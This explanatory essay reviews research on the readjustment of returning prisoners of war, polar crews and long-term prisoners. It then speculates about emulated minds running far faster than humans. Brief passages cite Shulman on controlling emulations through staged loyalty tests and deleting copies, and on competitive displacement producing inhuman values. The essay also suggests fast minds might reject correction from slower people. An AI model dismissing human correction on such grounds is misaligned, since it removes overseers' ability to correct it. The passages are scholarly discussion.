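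The 566 American servicemen who came home in the spring of 1973 had spent an average of 55 months in captivity. The Robert E. Mitchell Center for Prisoner of War Studies, a Navy institution in Florida, has offered former prisoners annual examinations ever since. It also examines a comparison group of naval aviators who flew in combat but were never captured, each matched with one of the 138 naval aviators who were.

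In *A Summary of the 42-year Follow-up of Vietnam Prisoners of War*, Albano, Raza and colleagues found that 97 of the 138 former prisoners were still alive at the end of 2015, the same number as in the comparison group of 138. They had expected the former prisoners to die sooner. Mental disorders were more common among the former prisoners. Doctors had diagnosed one at some point in 49% of those they examined, compared with 31% of the comparison group. PTSD had been diagnosed in 29% of the former prisoners from the Navy and Marines and about 4% of the comparison group.

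The men who had been away longest did not have the most PTSD, which suggests that absence was not its main cause.

| | Navy and Marines | Air Force | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in captivity | 59 months | 54 months | 35 months |
| Average time in solitary confinement | 47 weeks | 29 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Average age at capture | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Officers | 96% | 98% | 34% |
| PTSD at some point | 29% | 32% | 68% |

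The Army men had the shortest captivity but by far the most PTSD. This was despite doctors having fewer chances to find it, as the Army men averaged only five examinations each, compared with 22 for the Navy and Marine group. They were younger than the others and mostly not officers. Their captivity had also been different. *The Vietnam POW Veteran* (Hunter, 1978) describes how men in the South lived in bamboo cages, sometimes in chains, with little food or medicine. They were tortured less than prisoners in the North but were less likely to survive. When they returned, 55% of the Army men had nutritional deficiencies, compared with 11% of the Navy men. However, the Army group did not join the Mitchell Center's programme until 1997, and men with symptoms may have been keener to sign up.

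Comparing the Vietnam prisoners with those of the Second World War also suggests that the conditions of captivity mattered more to later survival than its length. Albano and colleagues cite research on Americans whom Japan had held for an average of 38 months in the Second World War. A third of the prisoners had died in captivity, and the survivors had a raised risk of death for their first nine years at home. Former prisoners of Germany, who had spent about ten months in camps where 1% died, had no raised risk. The Vietnam prisoners were away longer than either group but lived as long as their comparison group.

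PTSD can also last for decades in people who were never prisoners. In *The Persistence of Combat-Related PTSD Among Male Vietnam War Veterans*, Spiro, Pless Kaiser and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 507 combat veterans in 1984, 1998 and 2020. They found that 56% never met the criteria for PTSD and another quarter had milder symptoms that came and went.

### Torture, solitary confinement and optimism

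According to Hunter, Navy psychiatrists found two years after the return that men who had been prisoners longer were more likely to have a psychiatric diagnosis. Over a longer period, other factors stand out, including rank. In *Optimism Predicts Resilience in Repatriated Prisoners of War*, Segovia, Moore and colleagues (2012) studied 440 former prisoners. Of these, 252 (57%) had gone 37 years without any psychiatric diagnosis. The share was 64% among officers and 23% among enlisted men.

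The odds of staying free of a diagnosis were about five times as high for the most optimistic third of the men as for the least optimistic third. They were 1.8 times as high for men who had spent less than 26 weeks in solitary confinement as for those who had spent longer. By a rough measure, optimism by itself accounted for 17% of the variation in whether men had a diagnosis, and time in solitary accounted for 1%.

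But the men took the personality test that measured their optimism an average of two years after their release. By then, a man whose return was going well had good reason to be optimistic, so his optimism may have been an early sign of recovery rather than its cause. The records also can't show when PTSD began, because the diagnosis did not exist until 1980.

*Positive Adjustment Among American Repatriated Prisoners of the Vietnam War*, a study of 567 men, found that those who were more distressed on their return were less well adjusted about 30 years later, so distress at release seems to be a useful warning sign. Men who had been physically tortured tended to be more distressed on their return, though torture also had a beneficial effect in the researchers' model. After accounting for age, Albano and colleagues found that neither torture, solitary confinement nor length of captivity predicted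 how long the men lived.

Three years after their return, the longer men had spent in solitary confinement, the worse they thought their careers were going. Hunter warns against making too much of this, because many former prisoners set themselves very high standards and may have been doing better than they believed.

### Marriages and careers

While the effects of captivity faded for many men, trouble at home grew. Between the first and second year after the return, the share of the men's problems that Navy psychiatrists traced to captivity fell from 24% to 10%, while the share they traced to marriage rose from 28% to 38%. Three years after the return, 27.9% of the Navy prisoners had seen a marriage end since their capture, compared with 11.1% of the comparison group.

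This difference grew more slowly over time. *Marital transitions among Vietnam-era repatriated prisoners of war* (2005) compared 98 former prisoners with 98 similar aviators over 20 years. The former prisoners divorced more, particularly in the first two years. Younger men and those married for less time were at greater risk. The later slowdown may not mean that the couples had readjusted, since many of the weakest marriages had already ended.

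Hunter's account of the wives helps explain why years apart did more damage than months. Most wives waited at first, but in the second or third year after the capture they typically decided to get on with their lives, and some took a job, went back to school or bought a house. A husband who came home after one year might have found his old role still open, but after five or six years his family had learned to manage without him. Three years after the reunion, wives of former prisoners were still doing more of the tasks that husbands did in the comparison families.

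The wives had expected their husbands to come back changed, and many were surprised by how little the men's personalities had altered. The husbands had expected little change at home and found a great deal. Outdated pictures of the kind Schuetz described would explain why the husbands expected too little change, but not why the wives expected too much.

The prisoners agreed with Schuetz that they had changed, and most said that captivity had altered their values significantly. But when researchers compared their scores with those of the matched aviators, the only difference was that the former prisoners cared less about power. Those who had spent a long time in solitary confinement also cared less about wealth. Astronauts, by contrast, ranked power higher after landing, but they came home to careers that were going well. Nobody had measured the prisoners' values before their capture, but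 the comparison suggests that after several years of captivity their values were not very different from their colleagues'.

Careers were harder to repair. Sledge, Rozanova and Dorset compared what former Air Force prisoners and similar airmen wrote about their wartime experience in 1976 and again in 2003. The former prisoners described personal growth, but also lasting damage to their careers and families, while the other airmen mostly thought the war had helped their careers. The researchers concluded that the long separation from work, family and friends did more lasting harm than the suffering of imprisonment. Because the study relied on answers to open questions from men who replied both times, it can't show how large the harm was. But the former prisoners had experienced both torture and separation, and they were still writing about the separation 30 years later.

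### Does a longer absence mean a longer return?

The table lists the time courses for all the groups. "Anecdote" marks estimates that rest on individual accounts, and a dash means there is no useful estimate.

| Group and time away | Skills and daily routines | Relationships and work | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronauts, about 6 months | – | – | Much as before the flight within 10 days of landing; later changes unknown |
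| Soldiers, several months to a year or more | – | Most stress in the first 3 months; the average family then recovers | – |
| Exchange students, 8–10 months | Fitting in is easier after 6 months than after 2 weeks | Stress still slightly raised at 6 months | – |
| Antarctic crews, 12–15 months | Days or weeks (anecdote) | Some months before one doctor felt normal (anecdote) | Less openness after the winter; how long it lasts is unknown |
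| Vietnam prisoners of war, 4½ years on average | – | Extra divorces mostly in the first 2 years; family roles still different after 3; career losses still felt after 30 | Close to those of similar men, except for power |
| Long-term prisoners, 20–40 years | Weeks to learn to use a phone, longer to lose the embarrassment (anecdote) | 2–3 years to regain one family's trust (anecdote) | – |
| Holdouts, about 30 years | – | Yokoi married within a year and had settled within ten (anecdote) | – |
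| East and West Germans, over 40 years apart | – | – | 20–40 years by one projection; a gap remained after 30 |

Returnees seem to pick up practical skills quickly even after very long absences, if someone shows them how. Relationships take longer to repair after longer absences, but perhaps not in proportion. If a soldier away for a year struggles for three months, a man away for 24 years would struggle for six years at the same ratio. The former prisoner whose family came round in his second or third year took less time than that. But he is only one man, and an estimate of how long it takes would leave out anyone whose family never came round.

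Asking how long readjustment takes doesn't make sense for every loss, because some are permanent, such as missing a daughter's childhood or the years in which a pilot's colleagues won promotion. The longer someone is away, the more of their losses are permanent. For values, the gaps in the table are too large to support any estimate for individuals.

### Keeping in touch

If Schuetz was right, contact during the absence should make the return easier. Military Times' *Study: families experience generally few long term effects from deployment* (2016) reports that spouses who communicated more often with the deployed service member were more satisfied with their marriages afterwards. But happier couples probably communicate more, so the communication may not have caused the satisfaction.

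Deployed parents who call home a few times a week also get an incomplete picture, because they hear less about the bad days. In the 2016 RAND study, service members were more satisfied with their parenting during a deployment than before or after it, while the spouses at home were less satisfied.

According to Hunter, returning prisoners fitted back in more easily when the family had kept the husband's and father's role open. But to cope with his absence, the wife, who didn't know when or whether he would return, had to close that role at least partly and give his tasks to others. Keeping the role open can therefore make the absence harder to bear, and few families can be expected to keep it open after several years.

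### Travelling home slowly

Norris and colleagues found less distress among Antarctic expeditioners who had sailed home than among those who had flown, perhaps because the journey was slower. The Australian Antarctic Program tells its staff that a voyage gives them time to rest and shift gradually from one life to the other. It advises those who fly to keep their first couple of days at home free. Ben Patrick, who led Casey station, faced a flight of only four and a half hours and said nobody knew how they would react to civilisation.

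The explanation is plausible, but comparing people who flew home with people who sailed is a fair test only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Recently, for example, the programme has flown people to and from Casey and sent a ship to Davis, so any difference between the groups could partly be due to the station where they lived. The Australian Antarctic Data Centre's *Expeditioner and family reintegration* describes a project that set out to compare the two journeys and their effects on both expeditioners and families. A convincing test would randomly assign people from the same station to a ship or a plane.

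The British armed forces have tried a shorter pause, in which many personnel returning from Afghanistan spent about a day and a half in Cyprus to rest, have a few drinks with their unit and hear briefings about going home. Researchers at King's College London compared them with similar personnel who had gone straight home. Those who had stopped in Cyprus had fewer symptoms of PTSD and drank less harmfully, but they did not find readjusting any easier.

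### Debriefings and briefings

Australian winterers get tips for readjusting in their end-of-season debriefing. Former prisoners in Vietnam got much more help through Operation Homecoming, a five-year programme of medical checks and support in rejoining their families, according to HistoryNet. It began with weeks of examinations, which used a 477-page form. This care may have contributed to the men's good health in later life, but every returning prisoner was eligible for it, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with.

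Debriefing people after a frightening event does not always help them. In 2002 the Cochrane Collaboration, which pools the results of medical trials, found that a single session in which people talk through what happened to them did not prevent PTSD. In one trial, those who had the session were more likely to have PTSD a year later. An Antarctic debriefing that offers practical advice is different, and these trials do not show that it does harm.

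Telling people what to expect has also helped less than hoped. In a randomised trial with about 2,400 British personnel passing through Cyprus, a training session on coping with the return did no more for mental health than the standard briefing, although those who had it reported slightly less binge drinking. This fits the finding that accurate expectations did not help exchange students. A briefing can still give people facts they need, such as what a flat costs or that a marriage is in trouble, though the facts may be unwelcome. Aminah Elster, who spent 14 years in prison in California, had believed she would be reunited with her son and learned only after her release that he did not want this.

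When people are offered help may matter more than what the help contains. REACH, a University of Minnesota service that turns research on military families into advice, recommends offering couples help four to eight weeks after homecoming rather than immediately. That timing would also suit someone like Alexander Kumar, who felt increasingly detached over his first few weeks back from Antarctica. But the advice is based on surveys of when couples struggle, and showing that waiting works would require a trial comparing early help with late help.

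### Mentors and practice before release

In California, former lifers help those released more recently through the state's Peer Reentry Navigation Network. The Christian Science Monitor's *From life in prison to out on parole* describes a monthly meeting in San Francisco where about 50 people share job leads and warn each other about drink and hasty relationships. The programme has spread to 28 places. Its mentors have an advantage over professionals because they know from experience how it feels to learn to use a smartphone in middle age.

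One member's story shows how hard it would be to judge the programme by its failures. Clinton Thomas left prison in 2014 after 26 years and did so well that he met the mayor and appeared on television. A study that ended after two years would have counted him as a success. In his third year out he was injured at work, began taking opioids and then cocaine, and lost his older sister. He withdrew from the other lifers, broke his parole conditions and spent two more years in prison. His brother thinks that leaving the group contributed to his collapse, but Thomas may have avoided the group because he was taking drugs.

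Large trials of help for former prisoners in general have had poor results. The US Department of Labor tested a combination of mentoring, job training and individual support with more than 4,600 people at 24 sites. Two years later, people randomly assigned to the programme were slightly more likely than the control group to have worked, but no less likely to have been convicted or imprisoned again. Many in the control group had found similar help elsewhere, so the trial compared more support with somewhat less, rather than with none.

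Such trials reveal little about lifers, who rarely commit new crimes anyway. Suppose 4% would reoffend without a mentor and 2% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups, and the total would be roughly twice the number of juvenile lifers who have come home in the United States. A trial that measured loneliness, housing or scores on the ladder of well-being could be much smaller, and these are what mentors are trying to improve.

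The case for practising with phones and online forms before release rests mainly on reports from former prisoners, including those in the Sentencing Project's study. It is strong even without a trial of such practice, because people can certainly learn skills like using a cash machine, and a prison could teach them cheaply with a disconnected phone and a mock payment terminal. It remains uncertain how much easier these skills make the rest of the return.

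## What does this evidence say about minds that run much faster than ours?

The two Japanese civilians who came home from Malaysia in 1990 had been away for just over 44 years, longer than Onoda or Evan Smith. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would live through that much time while only 16 days passed for the people it had left.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example, quoted in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom imagines the mind watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, though at 10,000 times human speed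 a one-metre drop would seem to last about 75 minutes. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, such a mind might cope with the slowness of the world by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

A speed-up factor is the number of years of experience a mind lives through in one calendar year, so:

calendar time = experienced time ÷ speed-up factor

| Experienced time apart | Human example | Calendar time at a factor of 1,000 |
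|---|---|---|
| 6 months | An astronaut's stay on a space station | 4.4 hours |
| 1 year | A short Antarctic posting | 8.8 hours |
| 4½ years | The average American prisoner of war in Vietnam | 1.6 days |
| 29 years | Onoda | Just under 11 days |
| 44 years | The two men in Malaysia | 16 days |
| 1,000 years | None | 1 year |

Nobody can yet build a mind that runs much faster than ours. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026 is a worm that moves but can't learn. Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's central nervous system, but "we have not uploaded flies", as Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists expect a human emulation to take a few more decades.

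Running a mind much faster than ours would also take a lot of computing power. The forum post estimates that an emulation running at human speed needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can do 67 trillion of these a second. One mind at 1,000 times human speed would therefore need roughly 4 to 15 million such chips. The post estimates that the world will have about 40 million by the end of 2026.

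### Fast cities and saved copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of minds living at different speeds. He assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make and copy, and applies standard economics and social science to their lives. His typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a person. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so giving it 29 years of experience should cost about the same whether that takes 11 days or 29 years.

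Most of Hanson's ems are not isolated. They live in dense cities and tend to run at one of a few common speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below it. A typical em is just over three of these steps faster than a person. Faster ems have higher status, and cultures at other speeds are foreign enough to be exotic travel destinations. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, at the extremes of Hanson's range some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought. The closest thing in his book to a band of holdouts is a very fast individual or small team that spends a lifetime building one piece of software.

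Hanson also expects ems to age. A brain becomes less flexible as it adapts to a particular environment, so within a few centuries of experience an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical em works for about a century of its own time, or roughly one calendar month. Retired ems usually run much more slowly, so an em would come closer to human speed at the age when Hanson expects it to adapt worst.

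Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how an organisation could stop its emulations from changing. It would choose an emulation with the motives it wanted, test its loyalty in staged situations and save its state. It would then run copies of that saved state for a short time each, delete them and start fresh ones, which would prevent "ideological drift". The emulations would have to accept deletion, and Shulman argues that groups of emulations willing to accept this would outcompete those that weren't.

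A fresh copy has no memory of having been away, so it has nothing to readjust from. But going back to a saved copy erases experience along with any change in values. Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what a job requires, and that state will include whatever else changed during the learning. This may hardly matter after a week of training. But if an emulation has spent 20 years mastering a subject, restoring its old values this way would erase the mastery too.

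### A long absence from a home that stood still

Neither Hanson nor Shulman bases his predictions on studies of returning prisoners, crews or soldiers, and no research seems to compare such people with fast minds. The comparison therefore has to rest on assumptions. The ones used here are that a fast mind is a faithful emulation of a human brain, that experience changes it as it would have changed the person, and that it spends decades of its own time with little contact with ordinary people and then has to live or work with them.

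Even on those assumptions, none of the human groups is a close match.

| | Home changed little | Home changed a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Short absence** | Astronauts, most Antarctic crews | Krikalev, Antarctic crews during the pandemic |
| **Long absence** | A fast mind; no human group | Long-term prisoners, holdouts |

When a person is away for 29 years, everyone at home also lives through 29 years. Researchers can't separate the effect of a long absence from the effect of a changed home, because in people the two nearly always occur together. A mind that ran much faster than ours would experience 29 years of isolation in far less time, so it could return to a home that had barely changed.

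After 29 years of its own time, the mind would return to a world less than 11 days older. Its parents would probably still be alive, and its children would have barely aged. Its documents would still be valid, and phones would work as they did before, though it might have to relearn how to use one. It would avoid most of what former prisoners found hardest. But it would have half forgotten the place and might no longer want what it used to want. Nearly all of any value gap would come from changes in the returning mind.

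Schuetz's explanation of why homecoming is hard would still apply, but mostly to the people at home. Yokoi remembered a Japan that no longer existed. A fast mind's memories of home would be faded but roughly up to date, because little time would have passed there. Its friends, however, would expect it to be the same as when they spoke about two weeks earlier, and might bring up an argument that it had got over decades ago in its own time. They would have less reason to expect a change than Kent's brother, who told an old story about him at his wedding but had had 30 years to suspect that Kent might be different.

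The human evidence is weakest on how much isolation changes a person. The astronauts' values hardly changed in half a year, researchers have no measurements of the prisoners of war from before their capture, and the large changes in the Japanese surveys were among people who had stayed at home. No study has measured the same person's values before and after decades of isolation.

### Talking to people who think slowly

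To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person, ordinary speech would arrive at about nine words an hour. If a friend paused for five seconds before answering, the mind would wait 83 minutes.

A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours could still do much of its readjusting quickly, because some of the work needs nobody else. It could spend what felt like a month rereading old messages and watching recordings of home, and only 44 minutes would pass for everyone else. But it couldn't make other people adjust any faster. One former prisoner's family came round only in his second or third year out. If a family needed two years of ordinary life to trust a fast mind, the mind would experience 2,000 years of waiting at full speed.

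Unlike a prisoner, an emulation can shorten the wait by slowing down. Hanson expects emulations to change speed by moving to different hardware, and in his post *Fast em bosses* he imagines managers speeding up to match their boss for a meeting. People with biological brains can't speed up, so a real conversation with them has to happen at their pace. Some commenters on the essay *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* thought this would be no great hardship. One pointed out that an uploaded human might not want to run at the fastest possible speed all the time. Another said that if they got bored of watching a bullet cross the room, they would go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

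Slowing down would work well for a fast mind that lived alone. But a mind from a fast community would miss 2.7 years of that community's life for each day it spent at human speed. If it spent a month readjusting to its slow relatives, it would return to a community that had lived through 83 years, almost twice as long as the men in Malaysia were away, and would have to readjust there too.

The essay argues that fast minds would grow apart from each other too. On this view, cultures split when new ideas appear locally faster than they can spread elsewhere. A million-fold speed-up would make today's internet feel about as slow as communication before the telegraph. The futurist Keith Henson made a similar argument, citing the Roman Empire as a society that broke up partly because its communications failed. He assumed that people can tolerate at most two seconds of experienced delay in a conversation.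 At a million times human speed, light can travel only 600 metres, there and back, in that time, so he concluded that fast cultures would be at most a few hundred metres across.

Hanson disagreed in *Henson On Ems*. He wrote that people had integrated cultures when communication took weeks, and that they still have many cultures now that it is almost instant. History seems to support both points, though delay may still affect how close a relationship can be.

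For a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, distance would be a small problem. A signal that now takes a quarter of a second to cross the world would seem to take about four minutes. The longer delays would come from waiting for people to read, think and sleep. A reply after half an hour would feel like a letter that took three weeks, which by Hanson's historical standard is fast enough to hold a culture together. A reply after eight hours' sleep would feel like one that took eleven months. Two people who write to each other by ship both live through the weeks between letters and have something new to tell, but here only the fast mind would.

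### Would fast minds need to readjust at all?

Former prisoners and holdouts had to fit in because they needed wages, papers and somewhere to live, and because almost everyone around them had stayed at home. A community of fast minds might be large, rich and self-sufficient, so it might not face the same pressure to fit in.

In Hanson's scenario, people can no longer earn wages and live on their investments at the margins of em society. Their total wealth grows quickly, but their share of the world's wealth falls. Ems are grateful to them but don't respect them. Shulman likewise expects that emulations could soon outnumber people. If either is right, the people who never left would have to do most of the adjusting. In a milder human precedent, West German mothers began returning to work sooner after East German women joined their firms. Those newcomers were neither richer nor more numerous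 than their hosts, so a group that was both might well change its hosts more.

Fast minds might still depend on others, because they would run on machines that need electricity, cooling and repair, and physical work can't always speed up to match thought. If a power station took a calendar week to mend, the minds relying on it would experience a 19-year wait, provided they had backup power. That could give them a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever did the repairs. Hanson recommends integrating human and em institutions, which would give both sides more reasons to get along.

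A community can also support its members in views that outsiders reject. Onoda found it easier to dismiss news of Japan's defeat while Kozuka was there to agree with him. A million fast minds would have far more peers who could agree with them, and unlike Onoda, they might have good reason to think they knew more than the people trying to correct them.

The community's values could change even if none of its members changed their minds, as Japan's partly did when new generations replaced old ones. Shulman worries about a harsher form of replacement, in which fierce competition leads emulations altered to be more productive to displace the rest, even if the alteration risks insanity or changed values. He warns that the resulting population might have "quite inhuman values". Studies of returnees can't help to judge that danger, because prisoners and polar crews aren't copied and selected for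 productivity.

### From a few decades to a thousand years

A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would go through the equivalent of 1,000 years in one calendar year, about 23 times as long as the men in Malaysia were away. To extend the human evidence that far, researchers would need to know whether people's values keep drifting or fluctuate around a settled point. These patterns are hard to tell apart over short periods.

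Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance events shift someone's view by a typical 0.1 points a year on a scale from 1 to 7. If every shift lasts, the view wanders:

view next year = view this year + chance

If the person also tends to return to a settled view, and loses a tenth of any departure from it each year, the equation becomes:

view next year = settled view + 0.9 × (view this year − settled view) + chance

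The table gives the typical distance (one standard deviation) from where the person started, assuming that they started at their settled view.

| Time apart | If every shift lasts | If the person returns to a settled view |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.20 points | 0.17 points |
| 30 years | 0.55 points | 0.23 points |
| 1,000 years | 3.16 points | 0.23 points |

After four years, the version in which views wander and the version in which they stay settled differ by only 0.03 points. After 1,000 years, someone whose views wander could hold almost any view on the scale (the equation ignores the scale's ends), while someone with a settled view would hardly have changed. The four-year surveys that Kiley and Vaisey analysed fitted the settled version somewhat better, but even a small lasting change each year could add up to a large one over 1,000 years.

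Surveys of people at home may also greatly understate how far an isolated mind's views could drift. The people surveyed have colleagues, neighbours and family who let them know every day when their views are becoming odd, and those reminders may be what keeps their views stable.

It's also unclear whether any single mind would last that long. Nobody knows if a human brain, emulated or not, could store a thousand years of memories, and Hanson expects ems to retire long before then. A community could continue by adding new members, as human societies do, but meeting it would be more like people today meeting people from 1026 than like one person returning home. Modern readers can't follow the English of 1026 without training.

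### How far the human evidence carries over

The best argument for applying the human evidence to ems rests on Hanson's view that they would remain psychologically human. He expects engineers to make only limited changes to brains because they are so complex, and he thinks the features that support social life would be among the last to disappear. If he is right, the causes of trouble in human returnees should affect ems too. People who are apart stop updating their ideas of each other. They also come to care about different things when their circumstances change, which is how Sandal and Smith explained shifting values on space missions. Neither cause depends on how much calendar time passes or on having a body. Hanson also draws on past human societies when he predicts that ems, being poor and hard-working, would move towards farmers' values, such as honour, order and religion.

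On this view, a fast mind should readjust much as people do. It would pick up practical skills quickly and take longer to repair its relationships. It might never give up some of the values it had acquired, especially if it had company and those values still served it well, as returning to work early served the East German mothers in the West.

The strongest argument against applying these studies to fast minds is that they leave out what matters most. They describe people who returned to a changed home after a few decades at most, mostly as a weak minority. Fast minds might differ in all these ways. They could also pause, copy themselves or go back to an earlier state, which no human returnee has done. Bostrom's definition even includes minds with no human original, such as an AI built from scratch, and there is no reason to assume that isolation would affect those minds as it affects people.

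The objections rule out predicting how far a fast mind's values would move, or how many calendar years they would take to converge with those at home. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a faithful emulation would have some of the same kinds of trouble as a person, at least during its first few decades apart. At 1,000 times human speed, those decades would take about two weeks of calendar time.
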